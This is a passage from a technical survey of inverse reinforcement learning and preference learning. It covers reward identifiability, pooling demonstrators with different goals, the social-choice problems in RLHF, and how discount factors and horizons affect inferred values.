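In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well an observer who knows an agent's goal and has watched it in one environment can predict its choices in another. They assume that the observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the results, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the first environment. They write about AI systems, but their proofs apply to any agent that chooses whatever its own causal model of the world predicts will turn out best.

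One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two fifths of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of them and B for half. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how either treatment would work for the other three fifths once their blood pressure is good.

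If the AI's model predicts that A would fail for all of these other patients and B would work for all of them, its predicted success rates across all patients are two fifths for A and four fifths for B. If its model predicts the opposite, A succeeds for everyone and B for one fifth. Both models fit everything the observer has seen. The AI's expected advantage for A over B could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

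Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. If the AI has no other information about individual patients, and a treatment either works or does not, the observer can rule out B only if

P(A works and blood pressure is good) > P(B works and blood pressure is good) + P(blood pressure is not good)

where the first probability comes from patients on A and the other two from patients on B. The right-hand side assumes that B would work in every unseen case. If 95 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, and A worked for 80 per cent of them and B for 40 per cent, the two sides would be 0.76 and 0.43, so the observer could rule out B. This is possible because the new conditions differ little from the old ones.

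Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Small errors in the AI's predictions also widen the range. Errors of up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions widen it to between −0.55 and 0.88.

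People are harder to predict than this AI, because nobody knows exactly what they value and they are often wrong about the world. Despite the result, a machine that knows someone's values can still plan with a better model of the world than theirs. But the result makes a learned reward hard to test, because a machine that wrongly predicts what someone will do in new conditions may have the wrong reward or a wrong idea of their beliefs.

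### What better simulators and language models could restore

Better simulators could supply many of the missing transition probabilities and make rewards easier to identify. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learner needs only a small number of experiments to recover an agent's reward as fully as theory allows, if it can set any transition probabilities over a fixed set of states and actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if transition probabilities vary enough across environments, a learned reward will transfer to new ones even when the data don't fully identify it.

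However, human demonstrators may form false beliefs about each new simulated world. The players in Reddy and colleagues' study had between 9 and 18 practice rounds and still played as if the physics were different. An experimenter would have to let people practise until they understood each world, or infer what they believed about it.

Video models may also become useful simulators. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) trains models that generate video in response to actions, and rewards them when an inverse dynamics model can recover those actions from the video. This reward encourages the video to show the requested action, but it does not test whether the longer-term consequences are right. Getting those right matters more for a decision about a career or a law than for a move in a game.

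Stronger reinforcement learning can improve the solver, but a solver that plans better than people may predict their behavior less accurately. Video models are getting better at recovering the log of actions when someone has fixed the list of possible actions, as in the gameplay videos. Even with both advances, researchers would still have to decide whether the pilot's reflex should count.

The evidence is weakest for restoring shared beliefs. A language model could probably suggest preference, ignorance and temptation as explanations of Alice's walk, since the people in Evans and colleagues' study thought of them easily. Choosing among them would require information about Alice. Asking her whether she knew that the nearer branch was open would settle the question of ignorance, if she answered honestly. Asking whether she regretted the doughnuts would be less decisive, because people's regrets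 can be as inconsistent as their choices.

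## One demonstrator with one reward

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formally defines IRL for one demonstrator with one reward function, and the usual algorithms fit a single set of weights to all the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm averages feature totals across trajectories before it looks for weights, so it loses the differences between them. This did no harm in their driving experiment because they ran the algorithm separately for each driving style.

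Suppose a learner were given the recordings of the nice and nasty drivers mixed together. The nice driver spent no time in collision and the nasty driver spent 11.7 per cent, which averages about 5.9 per cent. That is close to the 6.0 per cent for the driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. From the average alone, the learner could easily conclude that the driver did not care about collisions, although one driver avoided them and the other sought them out.

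### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Pooling demonstrations can work well when people want nearly the same thing. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They divided the records, which covered more than 100,000 miles, into about 13,000 trips. They modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment. Their 22 features measured how many miles of a route were on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and how many turns of each kind it had.

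Ziebart and colleagues discarded trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, then used a fifth of the rest to fit one set of weights with the maximum entropy model. They called the result the drivers' "collective utility function". To test the model, they gave it the start and end of each of 7,403 other trips and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took.

| Model | Average share of the route matched | Trips with at least 90% of the route matched |
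|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier IRL method | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The drivers did the same job in the same city, and on every trip they were trying to reach a destination that the model already knew. They probably differed in how much they disliked left turns or slow roads, but if the shared weights were slightly wrong for one driver, the model predicted a route slightly different from the one that driver took. Pooling also provided more data for fitting the 22 weights. The training set contained about 1,850 trips, so fitting each driver separately would have left an average of 74 trips per driver.

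Ziebart and colleagues did not report results with separate weights for each driver, so the study does not show how many of the mismatched routes came from differences between drivers. They suggested that the method could personalise route recommendations by observing a single user.

### An average that fits nobody

Now suppose that half of a population values A 2 units more than B, and the other half values B 2 units more than A. If everyone is Boltzmann-rational with β set to 1, people in the first half pick A about 88 per cent of the time and people in the second half about 12 per cent. In the pooled data, A and B each get 50 per cent of the choices. A learner that fits one reward infers a difference of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, which means indifference, although nobody in the population is indifferent. More data would make the learner more confident in this wrong result.

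If 60 per cent of people prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, still by 2 units each, the share of choices for A is

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 0.576

and the inferred preference for A is ln(0.576/0.424), or about 0.3. This is not the average preference either, which is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4.

The learner can also be wrong about which option is better on average. If the 40 per cent prefer B by 10 units instead of 2, B is better by 2.8 on average. But the minority already picked B 88 per cent of the time, so the stronger preference can only raise this to nearly 100 per cent. A still gets about 53 per cent of all choices, and the learner infers that A is better by 0.1.

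Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward from a pooled fit as the utility function of a "mythical" user, where utility means how much someone values an outcome. A single Boltzmann model treats every disagreement as this user's random error, but people often disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement among people who label data can reflect ambiguity, personal interpretation or different values. It also cites a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which found that preferences about how AI systems should behave were subjective and varied with context.

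### Sorting demonstrations by reward

An obvious fix is to group the demonstrations that share a reward and fit a reward to each group. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) does this for recordings that aren't labeled with what the demonstrator wanted. The researcher chooses K, the maximum number of groups. The algorithm gives each group random reward weights, then repeats two steps.

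1. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that it belongs to each group. This depends on how large the group is and how well its reward predicts the recorded actions.
2. For each group, fit new reward weights by IRL, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging there.

In a test on a small grid with puddles, one demonstrator avoided the puddles on the way to a goal and the other ignored them. With the number of groups, K, set to 5, the algorithm sorted 12 trajectories correctly and found two distinct policies, plus three duplicates of them. Some paths would have suited either demonstrator, and the algorithm divided these between groups.

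In a highway simulator, one person acted out four driving styles, which differed in whether the driver hit other cars and whether the driver minded leaving the road. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues then tried to learn the reward behind a new recording in one of these styles. Sorting the earlier recordings by style first worked better than ignoring them or treating all the recordings as examples of a single style.

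Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each demonstration its own reward instead of sorting demonstrations into groups. They assume that all the rewards come from one unknown distribution, which the learner estimates along with the rewards. If most taxi drivers dislike left turns, for example, the learner starts by assuming that a new driver probably does too, and needs less data to estimate that driver's reward. In their experiments on randomly generated problems, the method's advantage grew with the number of tasks, while a version that assumed one common reward slowly got worse. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf approximated the calculation by random sampling. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes the exact calculation as intractable even for toy problems.

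Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed the need to choose the number of groups. Before the learner considers how well each reward explains a trajectory, the probability that the trajectory joins a group is proportional to the group's size, and the probability that it starts a new group is proportional to a number α. If α is 1 and the nine other trajectories form groups of six and three, the trajectory joins the larger group with probability 0.6, joins the smaller with probability 0.3, and starts a new group with probability 0.1.

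They compared the methods on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. They scored each method by how far the policy for its learned reward fell short of the best policy, measured under the true reward, so zero is perfect. Their method scored about 0.35 and found slightly more than three groups on average. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' algorithm scored 0.89 with K, the number of groups, set to 6 and 4.53 with K set to 3. It did worse with the correct number because it can get stuck in a poor grouping. Fitting each trajectory separately scored 0.52, which was better than grouping them with Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' algorithm at either setting.

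| Method | How it handles several rewards | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | Sorts trajectories into groups, with one reward each | The maximum number of groups |
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | Gives each demonstration its own reward from a shared distribution | Prior beliefs about that distribution |
| Choi and Kim | Sorts trajectories into as many groups as the data support | A prior over rewards, and α |

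In the highway experiments, the researchers also supplied the features and a model of the world, and assumed that each trajectory had one fixed reward. A learner may also put people with the same reward in different groups because their beliefs differ.

### Rewards without a common scale

Separate rewards are enough when each person can have a separate policy. A navigation app can suggest one route to a driver who hates motorways and another to a driver who likes them. But a town with one empty plot of land can build only one thing on it, so a machine advising the town would have to combine the residents' rewards.

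The natural way to combine several people's rewards is to add them up, but a learner cannot tell from behaviour how one person's units compare with another's. It could double all of Ann's rewards and leave Ben's unchanged, which would double her influence on the total without contradicting anything either of them did.

The learner could put everyone's rewards on the same scale, but it would have to choose which scale. Suppose Ann mostly wants a park, while Ben wants a library and wants a swimming pool almost as much. The upper half of this table scales each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1, and the lower half scales them to add up to 1.

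| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Ben, from 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | **1.10** | 0.80 |
| Ann, adding up to 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Ben, adding up to 1 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| **Total** | **0.91** | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The town builds a library under one scale and a park under the other. Scaling everyone's rewards from 0 to 1 treats the gap between each person's best and worst options as equally important, even if Ann needs the park for her health and Ben merely likes reading. Making each person's rewards add up to 1 gives Ben less influence over each option because he likes two of them. Both scales are judgements about fairness, and we couldn't determine which is right by recording more of what Ann and Ben do.

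The Boltzmann model infers larger differences in reward from more consistent choices, but this solves the problem only if everyone has the same β. If the learner sets β to 1 for everyone, someone whose real β is 5 gets five times as much influence as they should. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' algorithm also depends on a common scale. When a new demonstrator's group is uncertain, it adds the groups' rewards, weighted by the probability that the demonstrator belongs to each group. It uses the same β for every group, so a group of erratic people gets smaller rewards and less influence on the sum.

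If the learner uses only the order of Ann's options, the scale of her preferences doesn't matter. But social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, shows that combining people's rankings by majority can produce a cycle. Suppose three people rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. No single reward function can represent these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A.

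Voting by majority is not the only method, but Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) cites in connection with learning people's preferences, limits all the others. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
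- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that we can avoid Arrow's impossibility result by measuring utility as well as rank. If we can compare utilities between people to some degree, we can add or average them. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out combining human values, but a learner must either violate one of the theorem's conditions or use comparisons between people that their choices do not supply.

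### The voting rule in preference learning

Chatbot developers already combine the preferences of many people at scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and pick the better one. A learner fits a reward to these choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with a high reward. The standard model of these choices, Bradley–Terry, is the Boltzmann model with two options. RLHF learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations, but it usually also assumes that a single reward explains all the data.

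Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what this method computes when the assumption is false. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the learner's data, such as who that person is. They prove that the learned reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting score that is essentially the average share of comparisons an option wins against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a learner that can give each option any score.

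Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that when the reward fits the data as well as possible, an option that wins more often on average has a higher reward. This follows because the share of comparisons that the model predicts each option will win then equals, on average, the share it actually wins, and raising an option's reward raises its predicted share against every rival.

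This can overturn a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B and 40 per cent prefer B. With only these two options, A gets the higher reward. Now add answer C, a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers B to C, and the 60 per cent prefer A to both.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
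| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the reward can depend on how many versions of each answer are in the sample.

The 60 per cent also have a reason to lie. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and C's rises to 50, so A wins with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is well known for giving voters this incentive.

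The developer can also change the winner unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues describe a common practice of keeping only the majority's choice for each pair of answers, not the size of the majority. The learned reward then ranks answers by the number of pairs they win, which is called the Copeland rule. Answer A wins both its pairs, so it comes first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is therefore right that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference".

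Borda count partly answers the question of scale by giving everyone's ranking the same influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's position in that person's ranking, then averages these positions. As a result, strong preferences lose much of their weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If the information is worth −1 to the 80 per cent of users who find it a nuisance and 100 to the other 20 per cent, its average benefit is 19.2. The learned reward is still higher for leaving it out. They add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous in other cases, since a small group with extreme views could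 then determine what the chatbot does.

They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking of options by average utility, however many such comparisons it receives. In their model, a person always picks the option they prefer, so a low-income student's choice is the same whether the grant information has a utility of 1 or 100 for that student.

### Learning from people who disagree

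A learner can at least detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. Their training data mixed comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one, and did not include which instruction each person had received. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. When the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, the best version of their model did so on 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

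Scoring answers this way is useful for safety, but it is also a rule for combining preferences, one that lets a few strong objections count against an answer that most people like. In this test the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, and most people would accept that avoiding harm should sometimes override being helpful. They may not agree to give a minority the same power in a dispute about religion or politics.

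Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a learner must lose if it has only comparisons. Unlike Siththaranjan and colleagues, they assume that each person chooses with Boltzmann noise, so the strength of a preference affects how often people pick an option. But if each person makes only one comparison, the learner still can't always tell which option has the higher average utility. In the earlier example with a 60/40 split, A got 57.6 per cent of the choices. A would get the same share if 65 per cent of people preferred A by 2 and 35 per cent preferred B by 4.6. The average preference is 0.4 in favour of A in the first population and about 0.3 in favour of B in the second.

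Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a ratio they call distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and prove that, with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

for some population. With β at 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 more than 99 per cent of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. In the worst case, then, even the best method achieves only about 40 per cent of the possible average utility.

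For large β, the worst-case distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice this bound. Developers also usually keep the trained chatbot close to its original behaviour, and under that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback essentially matches the bound, with or without the restriction. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, without fitting a reward. For Condorcet's three voters, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

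This is a strong reason to prefer Nash learning to a single reward when people disagree, but it doesn't solve the problem of putting different people's utilities on the same scale. Gölz and colleagues assume that the same β applies to everyone and that a utility of 0.5 means the same for Ann as for Ben. Without that assumption, their average across people would have no clear meaning.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimates average utility from people's choices and the time each person takes to choose. Its tests include simulated data and real choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times can distinguish a strong preference from a mild one when the choice alone cannot. They are weaker evidence for comparisons between people, since Ann may answer faster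 than Ben because she reads faster or is in a hurry.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) separates learning individual preferences from deciding how to combine them. Its method learns a few basic reward functions shared by the whole population and represents each person by a short list of weights on them. A new person needs to make only a few comparisons, for the same reason that a short list of reward features reduced the number of demonstrations needed in robotics. A voting rule can then pick a winner from the individual rankings. The developer still has to choose the rule and decide who gets a vote, but people can examine and object to these choices, which is much harder when the rule is a side effect of fitting one reward.

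## Tasks with a fixed end

Adding up one person's rewards over time requires deciding how much next year counts relative to today and when to stop counting, just as adding up several people's rewards requires deciding how much each person counts. In robotics, an engineer decides both how to weight time and where the sum ends. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm takes the discount factor and a distribution of starting states as given, and each demonstration is a separate trial that starts from a state drawn from that distribution.

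### Trials that start and stop

In theory each of these trials goes on forever. In practice Abbeel and Ng stopped counting after a finite number of steps, H, and a footnote gives a rule for choosing it:

H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ))

Here ε is the most total reward that the cut may leave out. Each step is worth at most 1, so the steps from H onwards are together worth at most γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to ε and solving for H gives the rule. With γ at 0.99, the value in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, and ε at 0.1, H is ln(0.001)/ln(0.99), or about 687 steps. At the driving simulator's ten steps a second, that is 69 seconds, so a two-minute recording is more than long enough.

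The rule works because steep discounting makes everything after the first minute or so almost worthless. The cut at 687 steps leaves out at most a thousandth of the largest possible total. People plan over much longer periods. For someone whose discount factor is 0.95 a year, a recording would have to run for about 135 years to meet the same limit, and a 45-year recording could still leave out a tenth.

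Repeated trials helped the algorithm too, because its guarantee depends on the number of trials rather than the hours of recording. In the grid experiment, each trial was equally likely to start in any cell, so some demonstrations began in places that a competent agent would seldom choose to enter. A person's life is a single trajectory that can't be restarted. An observer can divide it into pieces and call them trials, but each piece starts where the last one ended. For example, what a woman does at 40 depends on the training she chose at 20.

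### Where a taxi trip ends

Ziebart and colleagues had to create their trials by cutting the taxis' continuous GPS traces into trips, using a time threshold to decide where a driver had stopped. Their model treats the destination of each trip as an absorbing state, which the driver never leaves and where no more costs arise.

The model needs costs to stop at the destination because it adds up the costs of the road segments without a discount factor. Any route that reaches the destination then has a finite total cost. If costs never stopped, every route would have an infinite total and none would be better than another.

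Even with a fixed destination, a driver can circle the block any number of times before arriving, so there are infinitely many possible paths. The maximum entropy model calculates a path's probability by dividing exp(reward of path) by the sum of exp(reward) over all paths, so that sum has to be finite. Suppose that each extra segment doubles the number of possible routes and lowers the reward by 0.5. Routes with one more segment then contribute 2 × e^(−0.5), or about 1.2, times as much as the routes before them, and the sum grows without limit. If each segment lowers the reward by 1 instead, the factor is about 0.74 and the sum is finite. Ziebart and colleagues note that when every recorded trip ends after a finite number of steps, the best-fitting weights always give a finite sum.

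The fixed destination also limited what the weights could describe. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers have the same preferences about roads wherever they are going, and their model does not explain why drivers choose their destinations. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published real-world application of IRL seems to be a Google Maps study, which also learned how people choose routes and fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. For value learning, whether someone drives to a bar or to their mother's house usually matters more than the road they take.

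### A plan longer than the learner's horizon

Suppose a student loses 1 unit of reward a day for 99 days of studying and gains 200 by passing an exam on day 100. Without discounting, she ends up 101 better off. A learner with a 30-day horizon counts only the rewards of the current day and the next 29, so it leaves out the exam for the first 70 days. Over each 30-day window that starts in those 70 days, studying seems to lose her 30 and gain her nothing, so no value for the exam, however high, can explain why she studies. If the learner assumes that she is competent, it must infer that studying is enjoyable or immediately brings something enjoyable.

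A slightly wrong discount factor can have a similar effect. With γ at 0.99, the exam adds about 74 to the plan's value for her on day 1 and the studying subtracts about 63, so the plan is worthwhile. With γ at 0.98, the exam adds about 27 and the studying subtracts about 43, so a learner that assumes 0.98 has to infer either that her reward for a day's studying is no lower than −0.63 or that her reward for the exam is at least 319. This illustrates Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong discount factor removes any guarantee about the learned reward.

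The mistake matters when circumstances change. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner which has observed someone doing boring tasks for 99 days will predict that the person will continue even when a shortcut to the goal appears. If the university offered the student a pass based on her coursework, a machine that had inferred she loved studying might turn the offer down for her.

Checking the learner's predictions may not expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans note that the theory that someone enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the actions in a plan like this. A learner with the correct goal can predict all of them, but small errors could make it less accurate than the wrong theory. If it predicts that the student will take two days off and she studies on both, it scores only 98 per cent.

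One could object that the right theory would also predict finer details, such as that a student preparing for an exam is likely to skip chapters that are not on the syllabus. Steinhardt and Evans call this kind of objection reasonable but answer it with an example from language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence of words predicted the next word better. The example shows that a more accurate account of a mechanism can predict less well than a cruder one, though not that it usually will.

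They also suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. For the student, these concern what she does after the exam. If she doesn't open a book for a month, she probably did not study for pleasure. But a recording that stops on day 60 doesn't cover that month, and a learner with no information about the exam has no basis for extending the recording past it.

### Alice and the deadline

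Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working has a utility of −1 and later brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. Waiting has a utility of 0, but the procrastinator can no longer earn the reward after the deadline. A fully rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, but the procrastinator does it on the last possible day.

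One learner assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise of unknown strength. After Alice had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that she did not care enough about the task to do it. When she finished the task on the last day, the learner's estimate of R jumped back to roughly its starting value despite nine days of observations, because only a high level of noise could explain the whole sequence.

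The other learner allowed for the possibility that Alice discounted hyperbolically, dividing a reward d days away by 1 + kd, as in Evans and colleagues' model of temptation. This learner never became confident that she didn't care.

For example, let k be 1 and R be 4, let the reward arrive two days after the work, and ignore the small penalty for delay. Alice values working today at −1 + 4/3, or about 0.33, and working tomorrow at −1/2 + 4/4, or 0.5, so she decides to start tomorrow. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. On the last day she can't put it off any longer, so she works, because 0.33 is more than the 0 she would get from not working.

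This Alice values the reward four times as much as she dislikes the work, but her behaviour shows this only because there is a deadline. Without one, she would wait forever and behave exactly like someone who didn't care about the reward. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting should therefore remain uncertain whether she cared. Many things people care about, such as getting fit or making peace with a brother, have no deadline.

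### What choices reveal about discounting

Economists face the same difficulty in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who repeatedly choose among a few options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from August 2026, explains that such choices depend on rewards, a discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to, but the choices alone do not determine all three. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With ten states and two actions, a perfect record of someone's behaviour gives ten numbers, the probability of taking the first action in each state. The unknowns are 20 rewards, a discount factor and 180 probabilities describing the person's beliefs.

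Knowing the beliefs is not enough to solve the problem. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that an observer who knows them can assume any discounting and still find rewards that fit the choices perfectly. Their proof starts in the last period, where the observer can infer the rewards directly from the choices because nothing follows, after setting the reward of one reference action to zero. In the period before, the log-odds of an action combine its immediate reward with the discounted value of what it leads to. The observer calculates that discounted value using the assumed discount factor, subtracts it and treats the remainder as the reward. The observer then repeats this step for each earlier period, back to the first.

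For example, suppose that in the second-to-last period the log-odds that a student studies are 0.5, and that studying raises the value of the last period by 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, that future gain is worth 9, so the reward for studying itself is −8.5. With a discount factor of 0.5, the reward is −4.5. If the student ignores the future, it is +0.5, and she studies because she likes it. All three explanations fit her choices equally well.

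*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) says that researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95. Yet estimates of it differ substantially between populations and between kinds of choice. The paper examines an alternative, estimating the factor from something that changes a person's future rewards but not their present ones, such as a regulation that will raise households' expenses later. If households respond to it now, they must care about the future, and the size of the response indicates how much.

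Many economists had assumed that one such case was enough to determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that, excluding values very close to 1, one case in general leaves a finite number of possible values. It leaves only one in some special problems, such as deciding when to stop doing something.

The table lists the main restrictions that help, most of them from the 2026 survey.

| Added assumption or evidence | What the observer can recover | Difficulty in learning human values |
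|---|---|---|
| People's beliefs match the real probabilities | Their beliefs, from a record of what followed each action | People are often wrong about the world |
| The reward is known, and the beliefs have a simple form | The beliefs | The reward is what the learner is trying to find |
| Beliefs, the discount factor and the reward of one action in every state are known | All the other rewards | A wrong value for the known action still fits the data perfectly |
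| Beliefs are correct, and something changes future rewards but not present ones | The discount factor, or a short list of candidates | People may discount differently in different parts of life |
| Beliefs and the discount factor are known, and the same person acts in two sufficiently different environments | The rewards, up to a constant | Few people live in two such worlds with the same preferences |
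| Several people share a reward but plan over different horizons | The rewards and the discount factors | Patient and impatient people may also want different things |

A clear end sometimes provides the missing information. The survey describes a study of people who read serial fiction online and can stop at any episode. The researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets nothing more from the serial, and they used this as a zero point to estimate the reward for reading on. The survey also notes that economists studying tennis took the server's reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and used this to infer what professional players believed about their serves. A zero point is harder to find for someone who leaves a job or a marriage, because their life continues and its value depends on what they left.

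### Impatience now and patience later

These results are harder to use when people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. In the economist Richard Thaler's example, people who would take one apple today over two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. A common model multiplies every future reward by a present-bias factor b, on top of ordinary discounting, so a reward of 1 in t periods is worth bγ^t now.

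Abbring and colleagues show that two separate changes to future rewards are usually enough to identify b and γ in principle. In practice, the data give a precise estimate of the product bγ but poor estimates of b and γ separately, which matters for long plans. A person with b at 0.7 and γ at 0.95 and a person with b at 0.95 and γ at 0.7 both value a reward of 1 in the next period at 0.665, but they value the same reward ten periods away at 0.42 and 0.03 respectively. A learning algorithm that assigned each person the other's parameters could predict many of their everyday choices and still be badly wrong about whether either wanted a pension.

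Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for reversals like the one with the apples, or for people who restrict their own future choices without any immediate benefit. Someone who locks up their savings apparently expects to be tempted to spend them and wants to prevent it. Only people who foresee their own bias provide this second kind of evidence. Alice, who believes every evening that she will start tomorrow, would never ask anyone to lock her in the library. Abbring and colleagues' results also assume that people foresee their bias, and don't readily extend to those who fail to.

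Even with a good estimate of b, a machine would still have to choose between a person's conflicting preferences. Economists often model a present-biased person as a series of selves who play a game against one another. For example, in January a woman wants to save from March onwards, but in March she wants to spend. A machine that manages her money has to side with one of these selves, and her choices do not show which one it should be.

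### When a shorter horizon helps

When data are scarce, a horizon shorter than the demonstrator's can work better than the correct one. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) showed this in four simulated tasks where the demonstrator's discount factor was 0.99. In two tasks only a few goal cells carried rewards, and in the other two each cell's reward depended on nearby objects. Xu and colleagues ran Ng and Russell's linear program and a maximum entropy learner with a range of discount factors, then counted the states in which the learned policy and the demonstrator chose different actions. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for both algorithms in all four tasks, whatever the amount of data.

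Their explanation is that a longer horizon makes more policies possible, which gives the learner more ways to fit the accidents of a small sample. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than

2R_max/(1 − γ̂)² · √(log(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N)) + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

where γ₀ is the demonstrator's discount factor, γ̂ is the learner's, R_max is the largest reward, |S| is the number of states, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under γ̂, and N is the number of recorded actions. The first term is the cost of having little data, and it grows as γ̂ rises. The second is the cost of planning with too short a horizon, and it falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The best value may therefore lie in between.

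The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, whose bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. If R_max is 1, γ₀ is 0.99 and γ̂ is 0.9, the second term alone is 90, and no policy can collect more than 100. The argument about the number of policies also seems to have a gap. Xu and colleagues state that only one policy can be optimal when γ̂ is 0. This is true for a single reward function, but a learner that can assign any reward to any action can make any policy optimal by giving 1 to the actions it takes and 0 to all others.

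Xu and colleagues recommend learning the horizon together with the reward. They set aside a fifth of the data, tried 20 discount factors on the rest, and kept the one whose policy disagreed least with the actions in the set-aside data. The resulting policy was almost as good as the best one that could have been learned from all the data.

Choosing the discount factor this way is sensible for copying behaviour from a few demonstrations, but it would be risky for value learning. On the student's 99 days of work, a short horizon combined with a love of studying fits every held-out action. The chosen discount factor is also a poor measure of the demonstrator's patience. In these experiments it was too low even though the demonstrator planned perfectly, so a machine that used it to judge a person's patience would underestimate it.

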